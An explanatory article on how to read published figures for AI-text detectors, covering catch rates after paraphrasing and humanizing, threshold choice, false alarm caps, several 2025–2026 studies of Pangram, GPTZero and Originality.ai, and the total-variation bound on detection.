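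The drop in catch rate after rewriting is a poor measure of a detector's quality. Suppose detector A catches 99% of unaltered machine texts and 70% of rewritten ones, while detector B catches 60% of both, with the same false alarm rate. B's catch rate doesn't drop, but A catches more texts of both kinds. Similarly, in Shill and Nandi's test, paraphrasing with DIPPER lowered RADAR's catch rate by three percentage points and Binoculars' by six, yet Binoculars still caught over three times as many paraphrased texts as RADAR did.

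### The expected catch rate in practice

In practice a detector receives a mixture of altered and unaltered text. If a share *a* of the machine text has been rewritten, then

expected catch rate = (1 − *a*) × clean rate + *a* × adversarial rate.

In the earlier example where the writer submits the original if the rewrite fails, the clean rate is 90% and the adversarial rate is 58.8%. If a fifth of the machine text has gone through the rewriter, the detector catches 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 58.8% = 83.8% of the machine text overall.

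The adversarial rate in this formula has to cover all the machine text that people tried to rewrite. The 60% from the same example can't be used here because it covers only valid rewrites of flagged texts.

The formula also shows when a more robust detector is better despite a lower clean rate. Suppose detector C catches 80% of unaltered texts and 75% of rewritten ones. A's expected rate is 99 − 29*a* percent and C's is 80 − 5*a* percent, so C is better only if people have rewritten more than 79% of the machine text.

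Usually nobody knows *a*, the share of machine texts that have been rewritten. It probably rises when an institution announces that it uses a detector, since people then have a reason to disguise their text. A reader can try several values of *a* and split the rewritten share by tool. For example, if a detector catches 90% of unaltered machine texts, 80% of those reworded by a chatbot and 5% of those run through a humanizer, and these groups make up 70%, 20% and 10% of machine texts, its overall catch rate is 79.5%.

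### What an unflagged text means

Let *π* be the share of all texts that are machine-written, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false alarm rate. The probability that an unflagged text is machine-written is

*π*(1 − *c*) ÷ (*π*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *π*)(1 − *f*)).

Suppose 100 of 1,000 texts are machine-written and the detector flags 1% of the human texts, leaving 891 of the 900 unflagged. If its catch rate is 90%, it misses 10 machine texts, so 1.1% of the 901 unflagged texts are machine-written. If its catch rate is 58.8%, it misses about 41, and 4.4% of the unflagged texts are machine-written.

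Both numbers look low mainly because people wrote nine in ten of the texts. If half the texts were machine-written, the same catch rates would give 9.2% and 29.4%.

These figures are averages over all writers. If one in ten texts from a humanizer's users was originally machine-written, and the humanizer gets 97% of its output past the detector, an unflagged text from those users still has a 9.8% chance of being machine-written, barely below the 10% chance before testing.

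### Jabarian and Imas on humanized text

In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), Jabarian and Imas tested three commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open detector trained on GPT-2 output. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés. GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a counterpart to every passage, on the same topic and of similar length. Jabarian and Imas then ran all the machine passages through StealthGPT, a commercial humanizer, at its default setting.

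The table averages their results over the four models. The first two columns of figures use a threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain machine text missed | Humanized machine text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.0% | 1.9% | 0.9% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 1.4% | 56% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 19% | 4.7% |

GPTZero had the lowest miss rate on plain text but by far the highest on humanized text. The other two detectors seem to have done better after humanizing, which is suspicious. StealthGPT may have made the text easier to recognise, but a change of threshold is more likely. Jabarian and Imas don't say which threshold the humanized results use. For their main results on plain text, they used Youden's rule to choose a separate threshold for each genre from the same texts they were testing. Pangram's thresholds were 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.000 for novels.

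With thresholds chosen this way, Originality.ai missed at most 4.5% of plain texts in any genre, so a 4.7% miss rate on humanized text would be plausible. But an ordinary user doesn't have these thresholds. The thresholds also raise the false alarm rate, which reached 0.8% for Pangram, 2.2% for Originality.ai and 2.4% for GPTZero in the worst genre.

Jabarian and Imas chose the humanizer, StealthGPT, themselves and declare no conflict of interest. They don't report checking whether its rewrites kept the original meaning, and one of their examples would fail such a check. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a news story about a training bill that a state senate voted down. StealthGPT's rewrite keeps the vote but adds that "a recent court loss" was to blame.

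A meaning check is needed to trust a middling catch rate, but not a very high one. Pangram caught about 99% of the humanized passages. Even if only half of them were valid, it missed so few that it must have caught at least 98% of the valid ones. GPTZero caught 44%, so under the same assumption its catch rate on valid passages could be anything from zero to 88%.

### Caps on tolerated error

Jabarian and Imas also propose a way to compare detectors whose scores run on different scales. An institution sets a policy cap, the highest false alarm rate it will tolerate. The tester then adjusts each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compares how much machine text each one misses. Earlier tests also fixed the false alarm rate, but here the institution chooses the rate based on how serious it considers a false accusation.

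| Share of plain machine text missed | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.1% to 0.4% | 0.1% to 0.3% |
| Originality.ai | 0.8% to 23% | 0.4% to 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 0.2% to 2.9% |

The ranges cover the four models. GPTZero's 100% comes from the way its scores bunch together. It flagged 0.7% of the human passages, about 14 of them, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Those passages probably all had its top score, so the only way to keep false alarms under 0.5% was to flag nothing. GPTZero is very good on plain text if an institution can accept 0.7% false alarms, but its score is unusable under a 0.5% limit.

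The study has too few human passages to test the strictest cap, 0.01%. One false alarm in 1,992 passages is already a rate of 0.05%, so Pangram exceeded the cap fivefold by flagging a single passage. Checking a rate as low as 0.01% would take tens of thousands of human texts. Jabarian and Imas also set the thresholds on the same texts they tested, and they applied the caps only to plain machine text. Their study therefore doesn't show how much humanized text any detector catches at a capped false alarm rate.

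### The August 2026 study of academic writing

A year later, another humanizer, Undetectable AI, evaded Pangram almost completely. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) took 642 published abstracts from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. About half dated from 2013 to 2015, before chatbots, and the rest from 2023 to 2025. Gemini 3 Flash rewrote each abstract once on its own and once with the whole article for context, then wrote a new one from the article alone. Karr and colleagues scored everything with Pangram and GPTZero at a threshold of 0.5, before and after running it through Undetectable AI.

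These are the shares flagged for the papers from 2013 to 2015:

| Text | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Original abstract, humanized | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Abstract reworded by Gemini | 64% | 38% |
| New abstract by Gemini | 97% | 84% |
| All three Gemini versions, humanized | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Pangram's false alarm rate was zero on 306 abstracts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1%. Unlike Jabarian and Imas, Karr and colleagues also ran the human originals through the humanizer. This hardly raised the false alarm rate, whereas DIPPER had raised it sharply for most detectors in Shill and Nandi's test. The humanizer seems to have moved both human and AI text to the human end of the scale.

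Karr and colleagues chose the humanizer and state that they didn't assess whether it preserved scientific meaning. It may not always have done so, since the humanized texts averaged 229 words and their sources averaged 180. But invalid rewrites can't explain a catch rate this low. Even if only one in five humanized texts were valid, Pangram would have caught at most 7.5% of the valid ones.

Pangram caught 99% of one humanizer's output in one study and 2% of another humanizer's output in a different study. The studies also differ in the version of Pangram, the kind of text and probably the threshold, so they don't show how much each difference contributed to the gap. Karr and colleagues tested only one configuration of Undetectable AI and warn that results may differ for other humanizers and detector versions.

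Karr and colleagues conclude that honest editing with AI now carries a higher risk of punishment than cheating with a humanizer. In their results, the detectors flagged 38% to 80% of reworded abstracts over both periods, but 4% or less of humanized ones. That contrast is real, but they acknowledge that their model was free to rewrite the whole abstract and often did more than correct grammar. They also warn against treating the two numbers as error rates from the same test, since reworded human text counts as human in one and as machine text in the other.

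Their results for recent papers are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, and GPTZero flagged 8.9%. Karr and colleagues call this inconsistent with the companies' claims of under 1% false alarms, but they say elsewhere that the flags may be correct because the scientists may have used AI. That explanation is better supported by the older abstracts. Pangram flagged 27% of the recent theology abstracts but none of those from 2013 to 2015. If theological prose alone triggered the detector, it should have flagged older abstracts too. Theologians' writing may also have changed, but AI use is the simpler explanation.

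### Epoch AI on imitated style

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, tested the June 2026 versions of the same three commercial detectors on a different kind of evasion, imitating a human author's style. It gathered 495 human passages of about 500 words from 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all from before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were shown five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style on a subject the model chose. For comparison, the model also wrote on that subject from a short, plain request.

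| Detector | Human text flagged | Plain machine text missed | Imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0 of 297 | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 2 of 297 | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 1 of 297 | 18% | 29% |

No detector missed more than 0.7% of the plain text. On average, the detectors missed 38 of the 297 imitations, or 13%, which is the figure The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports. A stricter standard for flagging text can't explain Originality.ai's higher miss rate on imitations, because it also raised the most false alarms, with 16 of its 19 on fiction.

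The imitations are newly written texts with no source, so there is no original meaning to check them against. This makes the test cleaner than most tests of humanizers, but also narrower, because the model could write about any subject. The result may not carry over to a student who has to answer a set exam question.

Some of the figures rest on few texts. Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations (48%), so the true rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 65%. The false alarm rates are also less certain than they would be with 495 independent passages, because the passages come from 99 authors, five each. A detector that flagged none of these authors could still flag up to 3% of authors like them. They are also famous writers, so the rates may be different for students.

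Epoch AI used each detector's own verdict and counted "Mixed" as a miss, since no machine passage was partly human. If "Mixed" counts as a flag, Pangram's miss rate on imitations falls from 10% to 6% and GPTZero's from 11% to 9%. Neither detector returned "Mixed" for any human passage, so counting it as a flag would have added no false positives in this test.

### What vendors claim

Companies usually advertise figures for unaltered text. Karr and colleagues collected several of these claims, including 99.98% accuracy on AI-generated text for Pangram, and 99.76% average accuracy with 0.08% false alarms for GPTZero. Epoch AI's results on unaltered text make figures like these believable, though 297 machine-written passages are far too few to confirm the last decimal places.

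Pangram claims to perform "above 90%" on text from all the notable humanizers it tested. It also cites outside work by Russell and colleagues in which Pangram's best model was 97% accurate on humanized text and GPTZero was 46% accurate. Edwin Thomas, writing on GPTZero's own site, presents GPTZero as the best detector for humanized text.

Two companies can each report that their own detector is the best because each chooses the texts it tests on. Jabarian and Imas's results support Pangram's side of the comparison. Karr and colleagues' results show that a catch rate above 90% doesn't hold for every well-known humanizer a year later. If a company has trained its detector on a humanizer's output, a high catch rate on that humanizer is useful to customers whose students use it, but it is weak evidence of how well the detector will catch text from the next version.

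The humanizer company Undetectable AI offers a refund if a detector flags its output, according to Karr and colleagues. Each refund costs the company the price of one rewrite, so the offer could be profitable even if detectors flagged a fair share of the output.

An outsider who chooses the texts can produce an equally one-sided number. A journalist at Indicator found a weakness in Pangram during preliminary tests and built 588 AI-written samples around it. Pangram labeled 86% of them as human. That figure measures how reliably that one weakness can be exploited, not how much disguised text Pangram misses in general. The journalist was nonetheless fairly impressed with the detector.

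### From low catch rates to impossibility

Some people conclude from low catch rates that AI text can't be detected at all. The best-known argument for this comes from Sadasivan and colleagues, who derived a limit on how well any detector can perform.

The limit depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. For any set of possible texts, a machine text and a human text each have some probability of belonging to it. The TV is the largest difference between these two probabilities across all such sets. It is 0 if the two kinds of text have identical distributions and 1 if the distributions don't overlap.

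The texts that a detector flags are one such set. The catch rate is the probability that a machine text is in it, and the false alarm rate is the probability that a human text is. So the difference between the two rates can't exceed the TV:

catch rate ≤ false alarm rate + TV.

The catch rate can't exceed 1 either. Averaging this ceiling over all false alarm rates from 0 to 1 gives a ceiling on the AUROC:

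AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

With TV = 0.5, the best possible AUROC is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875. With TV = 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595, little better than guessing. The first inequality is more useful for someone who wants few false alarms:

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Highest possible catch rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

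As Sadasivan and colleagues point out, a detector can catch 90% of machine text at a 1% false alarm rate only if the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text is at least 0.89. Even a modest overlap between the two makes that catch rate impossible at that false alarm rate.

The mathematics is sound, but a low catch rate doesn't show that the total variation distance (TV) is small, because the bound describes the best possible detector and the one tested may be far worse. A high catch rate does prove that the TV is large. GPTZero missed more than half of StealthGPT's passages, and someone who had tested only GPTZero might have declared them undetectable. Pangram caught 99% of the same passages with under 1% false alarms, so the TV between them and the human passages was at least about 0.98.

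Sadasivan and colleagues base their pessimistic forecast on the bound and an assumption that more advanced models produce text closer to human text. They acknowledge that this assumption is hard to verify because there are too many possible texts to measure the TV directly. They offer two experiments in support. In one, they trained small networks on artificial three-token sequences, for which the exact TV can be calculated, and found that it was lower for larger networks. In the other, they sorted GPT-2's vocabulary into five groups, replaced each token with its group, and estimated the TV between the resulting GPT-2 sequences and those from human web text. This estimate was lower for larger versions of GPT-2.

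The second experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because replacing tokens with groups discards information, which can only reduce the TV. The estimates are therefore lower limits on the true TV, which could stay high even as they fall. The forecast also doesn't fit current models, at least for plain text. Pangram caught all 297 passages that Epoch AI requested from three 2026 models with plain prompts, and it flagged no human passage. That result would be nearly impossible if the TV were small.

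This doesn't show that detection works in general, because the bound applies separately to each kind of machine text, and a rewriter could reduce the TV for its own output to almost nothing. Pangram and GPTZero both failed on Undetectable AI's output, but that isn't enough to tell whether its TV is that low or both detectors missed something another detector would find.

### Several texts by the same source

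The bound also concerns a decision about a single text. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* calls it too pessimistic because a longer text or more texts would provide more evidence. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) show in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that if all the texts in a collection come from the same source, either human or machine, the TV between the two kinds of collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collection grows. In their analysis, the number of texts needed for detection grows with 1/TV², so halving the TV takes about four times as many.

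Suppose that 55% of machine texts and 45% of human texts contain a certain phrase, and that the texts don't differ in any other way. The total variation distance (TV) is then 0.1, and one text is nearly useless as evidence. Out of 100 texts, a machine source will use the phrase in about 55 and a human source in about 45. A detector that flags any source with at least 57 texts containing the phrase has a false alarm rate of about 1% and catches 38% of machine sources. With 400 texts and a cutoff of 204, it catches 95% at about the same false alarm rate.

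Few students write 400 essays, so it matters how many texts a real detector needs. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2026) gives some evidence from tests of StyleDetect, which uses a neural network trained to recognise whether two texts have the same author, whatever their subject. StyleDetect scores a new text by how similar its style is to that of 100 known examples of machine writing.

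On Reddit comments, most kinds of evasion barely lowered StyleDetect's AUROC. When a model was trained to evade Fast-DetectGPT, that detector's AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.35, while StyleDetect's fell from 0.97 to 0.96. StyleDetect's AUROC also fell only to 0.96 when a model was trained to evade StyleDetect itself. Rewriting with DIPPER lowered it more, from 0.98 to 0.89.

StyleDetect had an advantage because it was given 100 examples from the same models, taken before any evasion, while the other detectors were given none. To see how much this helped, Rivera Soto and colleagues gave the same examples to a detector that compares meaning. Its AUROC was mostly around 0.7, so the examples alone don't explain StyleDetect's results. The generators were GPT-4o-mini and several small open models, which are old or weak by 2026 standards.

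Rivera Soto and colleagues then built a rewriter that imitates a particular person's style. It defeated every detector they tried, including StyleDetect, when only one text was available. They used embeddings to measure how well it kept the meaning, and the average similarity was 0.85. They report no human judgements, so some of the rewrites that evaded detection may be invalid.

They averaged the detector's scores across several texts from the same source. On Reddit, five comments were enough to detect the model trained against Fast-DetectGPT, while their own rewriter stayed undetected up to about 50. On blogs, which their rewriter hadn't been trained on, it became detectable after five texts. They conclude that detectors should judge collections of texts rather than single documents, and note that teachers often have a student's earlier essays and conference organisers have several reviews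 by the same person.

Averaging scores over a collection of texts is a good answer to the claim that detection is impossible in principle, but it has limits in practice. If a student wrote eight of ten essays and a model wrote two, the average moves only a fifth of the way from the human score to the machine score. A verdict on the collection also doesn't identify which essays the model wrote. Averaging removes only errors that vary from text to text, so if someone's natural style resembles a model's, all of that person's texts will score high, and a larger collection will make the false accusation look more certain. The false alarm rate for collections therefore has to be measured on many different human authors, each with as many texts as the person under suspicion.

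### Questions to put to a published figure

- Is it a catch rate? Accuracy combines correct decisions on human and machine text. If nine texts in ten are human, a detector that flags nothing is 90% accurate.

- What was the false alarm rate, and which texts set the threshold? *Humanized but Still True?* found that the official threshold for Binoculars flagged almost no AI text in trial runs. It therefore set a threshold for 5% false alarms on the same 92 human texts it used in the test. The study itself calls this an "oracle operating point", which ranks detectors but doesn't predict what a user would get. With 92 texts, the threshold also depends on the four or five highest scores.

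- Which verdicts count as a flag? *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) checked GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT. False alarms were rare when only "AI" verdicts counted, but became about ten times as common when "Mixed" and low-confidence verdicts counted as well.

- How much of each text did a machine write? In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the documents that were more than three-quarters AI-generated, and the Pangram models flagged at least a quarter of those that were less than a quarter AI-generated.

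- Who chose the rewriter, and could it use the detector's scores? A company testing its own product may have trained on the humanizers it reports. A critic may have searched for a weakness and reported only that.

- Did anyone check the meaning? Sadasivan and colleagues did ask people. Over five rounds of DIPPER, readers gave 70% of the paraphrases one of the top two ratings for preserving content (the 77% in the paper's introduction matches the second round alone). Repeated paraphrasing had cut the catch rate of a watermark detector from 99.3% to 9.7% at 1% false alarms. If 70% of those paraphrases were valid, the detector caught at most 14% of the valid ones, so its failure was real.

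- Does the figure cover all machine texts, or only those that the detector flagged before rewriting? Only a rate for all of them belongs in the formula for the expected catch rate.

- What did the same rewriter do to human text? Of the tests of commercial detectors described here, only Karr and colleagues' provides an answer.

- Which versions did the tester use, and when? Epoch AI notes that companies can update their detectors without notice. Humanizers change as well, so a figure without a date and version numbers on both sides can't be checked or compared with a newer one.
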